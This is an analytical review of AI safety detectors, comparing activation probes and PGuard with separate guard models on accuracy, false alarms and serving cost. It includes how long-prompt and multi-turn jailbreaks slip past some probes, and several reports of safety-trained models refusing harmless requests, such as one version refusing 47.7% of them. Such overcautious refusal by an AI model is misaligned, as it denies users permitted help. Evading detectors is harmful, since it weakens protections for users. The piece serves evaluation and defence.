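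| Native detector | Its overhead | Overhead of the classifier it matches | Cut in safety compute | Cut in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | 25% | 6-fold | 17% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 2% | 20-fold | 2% |

The probe cuts overhead by a larger multiple but saves far less, because the overlay it can replace already added little overhead. Comparing the probe with the 25% classifier would give a 250-fold cut, but the probe is less accurate than that classifier.

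Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. The researchers also tried a two-stage cascade, in which a native detector passes the traffic it flags to a classifier as large as the base model. This used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, with no significant loss of accuracy. When total overhead had to stay below 5%, the moving-average probe was the best first stage. By the cascade formula, it could pass on 4.9% of harmless traffic within that budget. The retrained layer could pass on only 0.75%, because it uses most of the budget itself.

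The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. The detectors read only prompts. The smaller classifiers might have improved with more training data or by learning from a larger model's outputs, which could make the comparison more favourable to overlays. Many of the harmless test cases were deliberately borderline, so false positive rates should be lower in ordinary use. Most importantly, nobody attacked these detectors directly. The human attackers had targeted Claude 3.5 models protected by other classifiers and did not know about the probes.

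### When traffic differs from the training data

In a January 2026 paper, Kramár and colleagues tested detectors on kinds of traffic that were rare or absent in training. They wanted to detect when users asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. They also prompted three Gemini models to act as separate classifiers.

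| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Plain attention probe | 0.3% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

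The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It did well on short prompts but missed nearly nine in ten attacks hidden in very long ones, where the harmful part is a tiny fraction of the text. The selected probe computes its weighted average over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but cost 22 times as much to train.

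Language models can have this problem too. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini classifiers, missed more than half of the long attacks. Another probe design caught all of them, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The weighted error hides much of this. The attention probe's 3.53% doesn't look alarming next to 2.04% because the average gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. In the final version, such a false alarm counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The researchers first used a ratio of fifty to one, which led to thresholds that missed very many attacks. With that ratio, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, lower than Flash's 1.32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.94%, but with the final ratio its error is higher than theirs. The paper's claim that probes perform better than language models at over 10,000 times lower cost therefore depends on the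 weights, or on choosing Flash Lite for the comparison.

The results for cascades that pair a probe with Flash are more useful to an operator. One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best one sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. However, the confidence intervals are wide and most overlap. There is good evidence that a cascade can come close to Flash's accuracy at a much lower cost, but not that it is more accurate.

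### What "no loss of accuracy" requires

Developers often support a claim that two systems perform equally well by reporting that the difference between them was not statistically significant. That can mean only that the test was small. Suppose one system catches 190 of 200 harmful prompts (95%) and a cheaper one catches 182 (91%). The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from the cheaper system being 1 point better to it being 9 points worse. If it were 9 points worse, it would miss nearly three times as many harmful prompts.

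A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the cheaper system. Before the test, the tester sets a margin, the largest loss in recall that still counts as no worse. The cheaper system passes only if the whole 95% interval for that loss is below the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the system above fails.

If both systems really have a recall of p and the margin is d, the number of harmful prompts needed for each system is about

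n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of passing a system that really is as good (its *power*). For 95% recall and a margin of 2 points, n is about 1,860. XSTest, a widely used test of over-refusal, has only 200 harmful prompts, so the smallest margin that gives the same power is about 6 points.

Even a 2-point margin may allow a large increase in missed harm. If recall falls from 95% to 93%, the share of harm missed rises from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase. Setting the margin in terms of missed harm may therefore be clearer.

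The formula assumes that the two systems see different prompts or make unrelated errors. Running both on the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because only the prompts on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 4% of prompts, about 780 prompts are enough.

Near-copies of a prompt don't count as separate cases, though. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) used twelve basic scenarios with six variants of each. To avoid treating the 72 prompts as independent tests, it calculated its intervals by resampling whole scenarios with all their variants.

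The cheaper system should also pass a non-inferiority test on false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, the test needs about 63,000 harmless requests per system, by the same formula. A company can collect that many from its own traffic, but most public test sets are too small.

### Errors in the test data

Wrong labels can matter as much as small samples. If 3% of the prompts labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect detector has a measured recall of 97%. Labelling errors alone could therefore account for an apparent loss of 2 points. Kramár and colleagues suspect that such errors explain some of the poor results on their jailbreak set.

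Low false positive rates are especially sensitive to labelling errors. In the service with a million requests, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about 1,900 requests, of which 900 are harmful. A tester who assumes that all ordinary traffic is harmless would count those 900 as false positives and report a rate of 0.19%, penalising the detector for catching harm. To avoid this, human reviewers should check the flagged requests without knowing which system flagged them.

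Test cases that resemble the training data inflate accuracy. Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks were built from requests that also appeared in the training data, and removed them, leaving 436. Even without copied examples, a test drawn from the same source as the training data is too easy. For Gemma-3-27B, Oldfield and colleagues' probes had an F1 of about 98 on held-out training data, but only about 88 on the separate test set.

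An average over several test sets can hide where a system fails, and the way it is weighted can change which system scores higher. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard for text and images, with a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard. ResponseGuard was about 150 times faster and had a higher average F1 on harmful responses, 77.31 compared with 76.56. But this average weights each test set by its size, and Na acknowledges that ResponseGuard led on the two largest text sets and trailed on the three smaller ones. If all five text sets count equally, both guards score 81.32.

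Neither weighting is wrong, but a tester should choose one before seeing any results and report the results for every category. It is also sensible to require the cheaper system to meet a set minimum in every category that involves severe harm.

### Attackers who adapt

All the methods so far assume a fixed set of harmful requests, but real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. A fixed set also tends to favour whichever system its creators did not attack, because the set consists of prompts that beat some other defence.

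The final comparison should therefore include people or programs that attack each complete system directly. The attackers should have the same skill, time, budget and knowledge of the design for both systems. They should be able to tailor their attacks to each system, since a method that defeats a guard may fail against a probe. In a cascade, they should concentrate on getting past the first stage, which uses less compute than later stages. With both systems set to refuse harmless requests at the same rate, the tester can then compare how much effort a successful attack took and how often it succeeded when repeated.

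## How well does a recent direct comparison meet these conditions?

*PGuard*, which Alibaba published in November 2026, compares native guards with separate guard models on accuracy and serving cost. Alibaba also makes the two main families of separate guard models in the comparison. Its Qwen team describes one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and several of PGuard's developers also worked on the other, which they present in *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The company therefore has products of both kinds, though the PGuard team still has a new system to promote.

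### How PGuard works

PGuard's added module reads the frozen base model's activations at three layers, such as layers 20, 24 and 28 of Qwen3.5-9B. The layer that best reveals a risk can differ from one token to the next, so the module learns how to mix them. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be a token's activations at the three layers, and w a learned list of weights. Layer i then gets the share

gᵢ = exp(w·hᵢ) / [exp(w·h₁) + exp(w·h₂) + exp(w·h₃)].

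The shares add up to 1, and the mixture is g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + g₃h₃. A detector head then turns the mixture into probabilities for 29 categories of harm. The team built three kinds of head:

- The *stateless* head judges each token separately and relies on the base model's activations to carry the earlier context.
- The *EMA* head keeps several exponential moving averages of the activations, some with a short memory and some with a long one, and learns how much weight to give each.
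- The *GRU* head, a small recurrent network, summarises the prompt and then updates its summary with every token of the answer.

### Accuracy and false alarms

The table gives average F1 over six sets of prompts and eight sets of responses. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that a guard flags. The last two columns give the share of everyday harmless text that it flags, averaged over the Alpaca and WildChat collections.

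| Guard | F1, prompts | F1, responses | Over-refusal, prompts | Everyday prompts | Everyday responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard GRU on Qwen3.5-9B | 0.836 | 0.860 | 13.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| PGuard EMA on Qwen3.5-9B | 0.836 | 0.833 | 13.6% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| PGuard GRU on Qwen3-8B | 0.830 | 0.845 | 14.8% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| PGuard EMA on Qwen3-8B | 0.827 | 0.858 | 6.1% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 0.834 | 0.830 | 7.5% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
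| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion | 0.814 | 0.866 | 10.3% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 0.833 | 0.881 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 2.2% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen writes a verdict on a whole text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as it arrives. Both start from Qwen3-8B, so the fairest comparison is with PGuard on that model, where PGuard's F1 on prompts is 0.4 to 0.7 points below Stream's. PGuard on the newer Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.2 points above Stream, but neither gap is large enough to matter.

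PGuard's best score on responses is 2.1 points below YuFeng-XGuard's but 3 points above Qwen3Guard-Stream's. The lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes entirely from one test set, S-Eval, where PGuard scores 0.881 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.633. Without S-Eval, PGuard averages 0.857 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.858. Five of PGuard's developers helped create S-Eval, and PGuard's harm categories come from S-Eval by way of YuFeng-XGuard. PGuard may do well on S-Eval because it shares the test's definition of harm.

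Which system raises fewer false alarms depends on the type of prompt and on whether prompts or responses are being checked. On suspicious-looking prompts, the two PGuard versions with the highest prompt F1 flag nearly twice as many as Qwen3Guard-Stream, while the EMA version on Qwen3-8B flags far fewer than those two, 6.1%, with almost the same F1. All four PGuard versions flag fewer everyday prompts than either version of Qwen3Guard, but more everyday responses. On WildChat, PGuard's GRU version on Qwen3.5-9B flags 7.0% of prompts and 4.7% of responses, compared with 10.0% and 1.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. If no exchange had both its prompt and its response flagged, each system would interrupt about 12% of exchanges.

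Some of those WildChat messages may be harmful, since they come from real users, but these rates are still far above the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its production system. An operator would have to use much stricter thresholds, and F1 at the tested settings does not show which guard would catch more at those thresholds.

The PGuard team also chose the thresholds differently for the two sides. It calibrated PGuard on held-out data, with a separate threshold for each category of harm. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the team used only its strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, switching to the loose mode raises the 8-billion-parameter Stream model's F1 from 75.3 to 80.1 on ToxicChat and from 74.0 to 80.3 on OpenAI Moderation, but lowers it from 86.1 to 80.8 on Aegis 2.0.

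Using the loose mode on only the first two sets would add about 1.9 points to Qwen3Guard-Stream's six-set average and put it ahead of PGuard. That would be unfair to PGuard, because it means choosing the mode after seeing the test results. But the strict mode also flags more harmless text, so a different setting could shrink or eliminate PGuard's advantage on everyday prompts. Qwen3Guard-Stream outputs probabilities, so the team could have calibrated both systems on the same data to the same false positive rate.

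PGuard's larger leads elsewhere are harder to interpret. On prompts about cyberattacks and weapons, PGuard's stateless head on Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.833 and YuFeng-XGuard scores 0.755. These test sets appear to contain almost only harmful prompts, which favours any detector that flags a lot. This head also has the highest over-refusal rate of the PGuard versions, 16.1%. On prompts with images, the best PGuard version scores 0.741 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 scores 0.474, but PGuard's training data include 78,247 examples from the training portion of SPA-VL, one of the eight image test sets.

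### The cost test

The team measured PGuard's overhead with SGLang, a program for serving language models, on Nvidia L20Z chips. The server handled eight requests at a time and 256 in total for each setting. Prompts had 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and answers had 512. In each of four rounds, the team ran the base model with and without PGuard on the same machine, alternating which went first. This is close to the paired procedure described earlier.

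The table shows the loss in output throughput, with the range over the three prompt lengths. The 35-billion-parameter base model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, and the 122-billion-parameter one uses about 10 billion. The last column comes from separate tests and gives the range over the three base models.

| Head | 9 billion | 35 billion | 122 billion | Before optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
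| Stateless | 1.1% to 1.7% | −0.9% to 0.8% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 2.4% to 3.7% |
| EMA | 1.8% to 1.9% | 1.2% to 1.9% | 2.1% to 2.3% | 4.6% to 5.3% |
| GRU | 1.3% to 1.6% | 1.9% to 2.9% | 1.4% to 1.7% | 3.3% to 4.9% |

The team also reports the change in time to first token and time per output token. Of the 81 figures for delay and throughput, only four are above 2.5%, and the largest is a 3.6% increase in time to first token.

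Three overhead figures are negative, all for the stateless head on the 35-billion-parameter model. In one of these settings, the server appeared to produce 0.88% more text per second with the guard than without it. Extra work is unlikely to speed up a server, so this suggests measurement noise of about one percentage point, which is as large as most of the stateless head's overheads.

A repeated measurement suggests the same. With 4,096-token prompts, *PGuard* reports that the GRU head reduced throughput by 1.48%, 2.02% and 1.65% on the three base models in one test, and by 0.90%, 1.09% and 0.92% in another with the same stated load. The second test shows a smaller loss on every model, so some unreported setting may also have differed. The paper gives no confidence intervals and does not compare the base model with itself to measure the noise floor.

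The main figures could be slightly too low because the team reports the best combination of optimisations for each base model. When measurements are noisy, the best of several results partly reflects luck. For example, one step meant to save time appeared to raise the EMA head's throughput loss on the 35-billion-parameter model from 1.68% to 3.63%.

Eight simultaneous requests is also a light load, so the guard may have been using mostly spare capacity. In a separate test, the team saturated the chip. The GRU version whose accuracy matches the one on Qwen3.5-9B then had an overhead of 3.6% over the base model alone, more than twice the 1.3% to 1.6% in the table. The higher figure is the better planning estimate for a large service that keeps its chips busy.

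The comparison also leaves out some of the memory the guard needs. For the EMA and GRU heads, the team set SGLang to reserve 80% of the chip's memory for weights and caches, compared with 90% for the stateless head, presumably to leave room for the detector's working data. The unguarded model got the same 80%. This isolates the guard's effect on speed, but an operator without a guard could use the extra 10%. On an 80-gigabyte chip, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 18 gigabytes, so the space for caches would fall from 54 to 46 gigabytes (about 15%). With eight users this probably makes no difference, but on a full server it could reduce the number of users.

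### Does a separate guard cost 2.7 times as much?

*PGuard* states that serving a second large model as a guard raises the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the base model alone. The claim accompanies a chart of accuracy against cost, and the chart's caption says the team measured cost with SGLang on the same chip at saturation. Neither the text nor the appendices state which guard produced the 2.7 figure, which base model it protected, or how long the prompts and answers were. The paper gives detailed serving settings only for PGuard and the unguarded models.

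These details greatly affect how many operations a guard adds. As calculated earlier, an 8-billion-parameter guard that reads each exchange once adds 89% to the operations of a 9-billion-parameter base model, for a total of 1.9 times the base model's operations. If the guard checks a 2,048-token prompt first and then rereads it with a 512-token answer, it processes 4,608 tokens instead of 2,560 and adds 160%, for a total of 2.6 times. So 2.7 times is believable for a large guard beside a base model of about the same size, particularly if the guard rereads the prompt. Beside a dense 70-billion-parameter model, the same guard would add only 21%, even if it reread the prompt.

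All the separate guards in the accuracy tests have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, although both Alibaba families include a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The comparison should have included the small YuFeng-XGuard, because it scores close to both its larger version and PGuard. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it had an average F1 of 82.5 on prompts and 84.8 on responses, compared with 82.8 and 85.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version. On the six prompt sets that the PGuard team used, it averages 84.1, slightly above PGuard's 83.6. Those two averages come from different papers, whose results for the larger YuFeng-XGuard differ by about 0.6 points, so they do not show that the small guard is better than PGuard.

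The small guard would greatly change the comparison of computing requirements. Used with the same 9-billion-parameter model, it would add about 7% to the operations if it read everything once, or 12% if it reread the prompt.

| Separate guard | Total cost with the guard | Saving on the whole bill from using PGuard at 1.036 |
|---|---|---|
| The large guard in the 2.7 claim | 2.7 | 62% |
| 0.6 billion, rereading the prompt | 1.12 | 8% |
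| 0.6 billion, reading once | 1.07 | 3% |

The last two rows are calculated from operation counts, whereas PGuard's 1.036 is a measurement. A small guard's real overhead would probably be higher than the figure calculated from its operation count, as PGuard's is. Measuring the size of the saving would require running the small guard on the same saturated chip.

The published account also gives no sign that the team optimised PGuard and the separate guards equally. It details PGuard's optimisations, which cut the throughput loss by more than half in most cases, but describes no such work on the separate guards. It also groups YuFeng-XGuard with guards that generate reasoning before a verdict. According to Lin and colleagues, YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict in the first token, and the explanation that follows is optional. If the PGuard team timed YuFeng-XGuard with its explanations, the measured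 time included generating text that an operator could switch off.

The *Persona Guardrail* team reports that optimising how it serves its guard cut the time per call by about 30% compared with its earlier general-purpose serving system. The team limits the guard's output to one token, reuses cached work on the fixed part of the prompt, and splits the serving work across specialised parts of the system.

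*SentGuard* (2026) describes a separate guard that checks an answer about every ten tokens. Each call takes 36 milliseconds. If the base model waits for all 16 calls, they add 576 milliseconds. If the guard checks one piece while the base model writes the next, the added delay is only 102.5 milliseconds, even with a base model that produces 320 tokens per second. Running them in parallel reduces the delay but not the compute, and the figures come from simulated replays. Still, a comparison of delay that included only the waiting version would be misleading.

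The cost comparison also omits cascades made only of overlays. A 0.6-billion-parameter guard that passed 5% of exchanges to an 8-billion-parameter one would add about 11% to the base model's operations, if each guard processed the exchange once. The team could have tested whether such a cascade would also be as accurate as the large guard alone.

### What the comparison supports

| Condition | What the PGuard team did |
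|---|---|
| Base model | Tested PGuard on Qwen3-8B, the model from which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guards start |
| Test sets | Used the same text test sets for PGuard and the main overlays |
| Training data | Trained PGuard on about 229,000 text examples; Qwen3Guard-Gen had 1.19 million and YuFeng-XGuard 2.8 million |
| Harm policy | Adapted YuFeng-XGuard's categories; Qwen3Guard has its own |
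| False positive rate | Did not match it |
| Optimisation | Described it for PGuard only |
| Choice of overlay | Tested separate guards of 7 to 12 billion parameters |
| Attackers | Used fixed test sets, with no attacks adapted to each system |

The best-supported finding is that PGuard adds little overhead. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the overhead is below 5% even at saturation and with a percentage point added for noise. This finding does not depend on which overlay the team chose, because the comparison is with the unguarded model. It also depends little on the special engineering, since the unoptimised versions lost at most 5.3% of throughput under light load.

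The results also give reasonable evidence that a frozen model's activations contain most of what a dedicated guard needs. On the same Qwen3-8B model, PGuard comes within a point of Qwen3Guard-Stream on prompts, with far less training data than Qwen3Guard-Gen or YuFeng-XGuard had. Equal data might improve PGuard's relative position. However, the results do not establish that PGuard is as accurate at the same false positive rate, and YuFeng-XGuard does better on responses.

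The claim about relative cost is the weakest of the three. The study gives no basis for applying the factor of 2.7 to overlays in general, although an operator who now runs an 8-billion-parameter guard on every exchange, beside a model of similar size, could probably save a great deal by switching to PGuard.

### Using both

The PGuard team also tested a cascade in which PGuard screens everything and passes whatever it flags to YuFeng-XGuard. The base model was Qwen3.5-Flash, another name for the 35-billion-parameter model, and the test used jailbreak prompts from S-Eval.

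| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 90.77 | 95.16 | 92.91 |
| PGuard alone | 95.16 | 95.16 | 95.16 |
| PGuard, then YuFeng-XGuard | 98.33 | 95.16 | 96.72 |

The percentages are consistent with a test that has only 62 harmful items. If so, PGuard catches 59 of them and raises three false alarms, and the cascade catches the same 59 and raises one. The gain in F1 would come from two items, which is too few to show a real difference.

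The results on harmless answers from Alpaca are more convincing. The cascade cut the share blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%, or from about 61 responses to 16. PGuard escalated so few that the second guard had about 99.8% less to read. The saving may be smaller on ordinary traffic, since PGuard's GRU version on Qwen3.5-9B flags 7.0% of WildChat prompts. If the second guard adds 89% to the cost of every exchange it reads, escalating 7% of exchanges would add 6.2% to the total cost, which is more than PGuard itself adds.

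Recall is the same in all three rows. The cascade blocks an item only if both guards flag it, so equal recall means that PGuard and YuFeng-XGuard missed the same harmful items. Running YuFeng-XGuard on every exchange would therefore have caught no more harmful items in this test. A guard that misses different items might have caught some of them, but only if it ran on exchanges that PGuard had not flagged.

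## Which costs and savings does the inference bill leave out?

PGuard slows a busy server by only a few percent, but Alibaba has to train its added module again for every base model. A throughput test leaves that work out. An operator who pays more up front for a native design needs enough traffic to earn the money back:

break-even volume = extra fixed cost / saving per token

In an invented example, serving the base model costs $1 per million tokens. An overlay adds 10% and a native design adds 2%, so the native design saves 8 cents per million tokens. But adapting the native design to each new release of the base model costs $60,000 more than adapting the overlay. The native design therefore breaks even after 750 billion tokens per release, or about 4.1 billion a day if the operator replaces the base model every six months.

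If the operator turns the overlay into a cascade, which cuts its overhead to 3%, the native design saves only 1 cent per million tokens.

| Overlay's overhead | Break-even volume | Per day, new model every 6 months | Per day, new model every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 750 billion | 4.1 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 3% | 6 trillion | 33 billion | 66 billion |

Estimating the break-even point against the cascade also requires very precise measurement. If the gap between the two overheads is uncertain by one percentage point, the native design could break even at 3 trillion tokens or never.

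### Training and upkeep

Training a probe can cost almost nothing. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained one to spot toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2, a small, older model, using 2,000 labelled comments and about four minutes on a laptop. Running a probe inside serving software takes far more work. Khatri's open-source library for doing so has about 10,800 lines of code. The serving program vLLM mixes many users' tokens in each batch and changes the mix at every step, so the library has to track which activations belong to which user. In Llama-type models, vLLM also delays one addition until a later layer, so a probe attached in the obvious place reads the wrong values.

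The library supports only one minor version of vLLM, so an upgrade may mean repeating some of this work. It also can't use CUDA graphs, a feature that records a series of kernel launches and replays them to save time. Giving up this feature may slow every request, and the probe's overhead should include that slowdown. Khatri measured overhead only for GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where it was too small to distinguish from measurement noise, and makes no claim about graphics chips. The PGuard team's low overheads suggest that good engineering can avoid much of the slowdown, but that engineering is a fixed cost.

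Khatri also warns that probes can get worse when the base model, the prompt template or the subject matter changes. For each release, the operator therefore has to collect new activations, set a new threshold and run a new round of tests. A guard that reads text may keep working without retraining, but the operator still has to test it, because the new model may write differently. The $60,000 in the example should cover only the difference between the work needed for the probe and the work needed for the guard.

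Both designs need labelled examples. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a separate guard that scores each token as the base model writes it, which required token-by-token labels for 29,000 exchanges. They tried two automatic ways of finding the harmful words and rejected both after checking the results by hand. They then had a language model pick out the harmful sentences, and labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. The *SentGuard* team needed only one chip for training, but first had to build a set of 62,000 annotated full and partial conversations. Labelled text remains useful when the base model changes, since a developer can run it through the new model to get new activations, so a native design should not be charged for the same labels at every release.

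Few papers report training time and inference time side by side. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for SafeEnd, a defence that appends one fixed example of a refused request to every prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeEnd needs no training and adds about 0.05 seconds per query. Two rival methods, MUSE and MTSA, take 4.2 and 5.5 hours to fine-tune the base model.

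By the break-even formula, the 4.2 hours of training equal the time SafeEnd adds over about 300,000 queries. The published comparison doesn't say how many chips were used for training. With eight chips, break-even would rise to 2.4 million queries, which is still few for a large service. Training time is therefore a weak argument for SafeEnd at scale. The side effects of fine-tuning are a better argument. MUSE raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused from 9% to 28%, and lowered its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 78.1 to 75.8. With SafeEnd, the figures were 9.2% and 77.8.

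### Loss of ability after safety training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect in reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety examples from either SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning before the answer, or DirectRefusal, whose examples contain a short fixed thought and a refusal. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy, assuming that every answer costs the same to produce and that a wrong answer is worthless.

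| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers | Relative cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% | 1.00 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% | 1.13 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% | 1.95 |

Training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. About 1.3 chip-hours of training on DirectRefusal nearly doubled the cost of a correct answer. Training on SafeChain raised that cost by 13%, which is still more than the overlay adds in the invented example.

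These crude methods used a small dataset with no reasoning problems mixed in to preserve the model's skills. Better methods preserve more of those skills, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the remedies tried so far still left a slight loss.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, come close to removing it. They train on safety and reasoning together, and at each step calculate a direction of change that improves safety, s, and one that improves reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that s·r is negative, they replace s with

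s − (s·r / |r|²) r.

This subtracts the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. What remains is at right angles to r, so a small step along it leaves reasoning roughly unchanged. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average score on five general tests was 65.5 before training and 64.8 after. Five other safety methods lowered it to between 60.0 and 63.5. The 0.7-point drop is about how much the average would fall from one more wrong answer on the smallest test, a 30-question mathematics exam.

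But the model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On three sets of harmless prompts, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% on average, and the version trained with *SAVeR²* refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%. The safety scores published with the 64.8 match those of the version trained without the harmless examples, so the model that kept its reasoning ability seems to be the one that refused nearly half of these prompts.

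The hardware needed also grows steeply with model size. Sun and colleagues used eight chips for models of up to 14 billion parameters and 1,024 for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. DeepSeek-R1's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

Only designs that retrain the base model have this cost. A probe or a module added to a frozen model doesn't change the model's answers unless it raises an alarm. An overlay still has this cost if the model behind it has also had refusal training.

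### Reviews and wrongful refusals

In the invented example, a request of 1,000 tokens costs a tenth of a cent to serve, and the native design saves 0.008 cents of that, or $8 per 100,000 requests. Suppose a person reviews each flagged request at a cost of $1. If the native design flags eight more requests per 100,000 than the overlay, the extra reviews use up the whole saving. Eight more wrongful refusals would do the same if each wasted a dollar's worth of a user's time. A difference in false positive rate too small for most test sets to detect can therefore outweigh the entire difference in compute cost.

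Reviewers are more useful if the detector can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. When Na had ResponseGuard refer the least certain half of its test cases onward, its error rate was 5.5% on the rest, compared with 17.2% on all cases. The error rate in the referred half must therefore have been about 29%. No large service could have people read half its traffic, but ordinary traffic contains far fewer difficult cases than a safety test, so a smaller share should need review.

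### Savings from stopping early

A safety system offsets some of its cost if it stops the base model from writing harmful answers. If a share q of answers would be harmful and the system prevents a share s of their text, it saves about q × s of the cost of generation.

Na also ran ResponseGuard after every sentence of harmful answers. It interrupted 95% of the answers, typically 7% of the way in, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Stopping them early would save 44% of generation in a test where half the answers are harmful, but 0.09% in a service where one answer in 1,000 is harmful.

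Blocking a prompt saves the cost of generating an answer, and also the cost of reading the prompt if the check runs first. The saving is smaller if the model has refusal training, because it would have answered many of those prompts with a short refusal. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) proposes cutting even refusals short or handing them to a smaller model.

In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) run a probe inside the decoding loop, which takes under a millisecond per token. They compare it with a separate moderation model that reads the finished answer and, they say, doubles inference cost. Doubling is plausible only if the moderation model is about as large as the base model. Under the 2N rule (about two operations per parameter per token), a 4-billion-parameter moderation model adds about 15% to the inference compute of a 27-billion-parameter base model.

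Stopping early can account for little of the saving in ordinary use, despite the paper's title. If the probe takes half a millisecond and the base model takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token, checking adds 2.5% to the time for every answer, far more than the 0.09% it might save by stopping harmful answers early. Nearly all the saving must come from not running a separate guard. Shu and colleagues describe their probe as a surrogate "optimized for latency rather than accuracy", so the comparison is not at equal accuracy.

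False alarms can make early stopping look better than it is. *SentGuard* reports catching 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. At those rates, in a million answers of which 1,000 were harmful, it would stop about 905 harmful answers and 74,000 harmless ones. The bill would fall, but mostly because users lost answers they wanted, and many would ask again. The false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary traffic.

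Some guards also stop an answer too soon. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers, and two streaming guards tended to intervene before it. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so harmless text can also trigger them if it contains a term associated with chemical or biological weapons.

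An early stop isn't always a mistake, though. Li and colleagues train their guard to predict harm from an unfinished answer, and it needs only 18% of an answer on average. To separate correct early stops from false alarms, a tester can let the stopped answers run to the end offline and count the saved tokens only where the full answer is harmful. The tester should count these savings for add-on systems as well as built-in ones, since the guards from Li and colleagues and the *SentGuard* team are both add-ons.

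### Upkeep at DoorDash

DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, screens messages between customers and couriers with a moderation cascade called SafeChat. In *SafeChat*, a post on the company's engineering blog, Pereira (2025) describes in unusual detail how DoorDash built and maintains the system. The first version had three layers: a free moderation service that cleared about 90% of messages, a cheap language model and an expensive one. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million data points from this system to train its own classifier, which replaced the first two layers.

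In a 2026 talk about SafeChat, Pereira described the work of building and maintaining the system. DoorDash spent about six weeks just collecting data. It has since trained the classifier nine times, once because abusive messages with abbreviations were getting through. When staff noticed that most complaints were about disrespect, which the system didn't measure, they added it to the language model's scoring. Before a new check goes live, people grade its decisions on about 1,000 past cases. DoorDash tried larger samples, but the graders stopped paying attention. For comparison, showing that recall has fallen by no more than 2 points takes about 1,860 harmful cases per system, according to the formula in the section on accuracy.

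Training is a recurring cost across nine versions, although Pereira called it a one-time cost. It is still worthwhile at DoorDash's volume of 4 million messages a day. The company ruled out sending every message to a language model because of the cost and delay.

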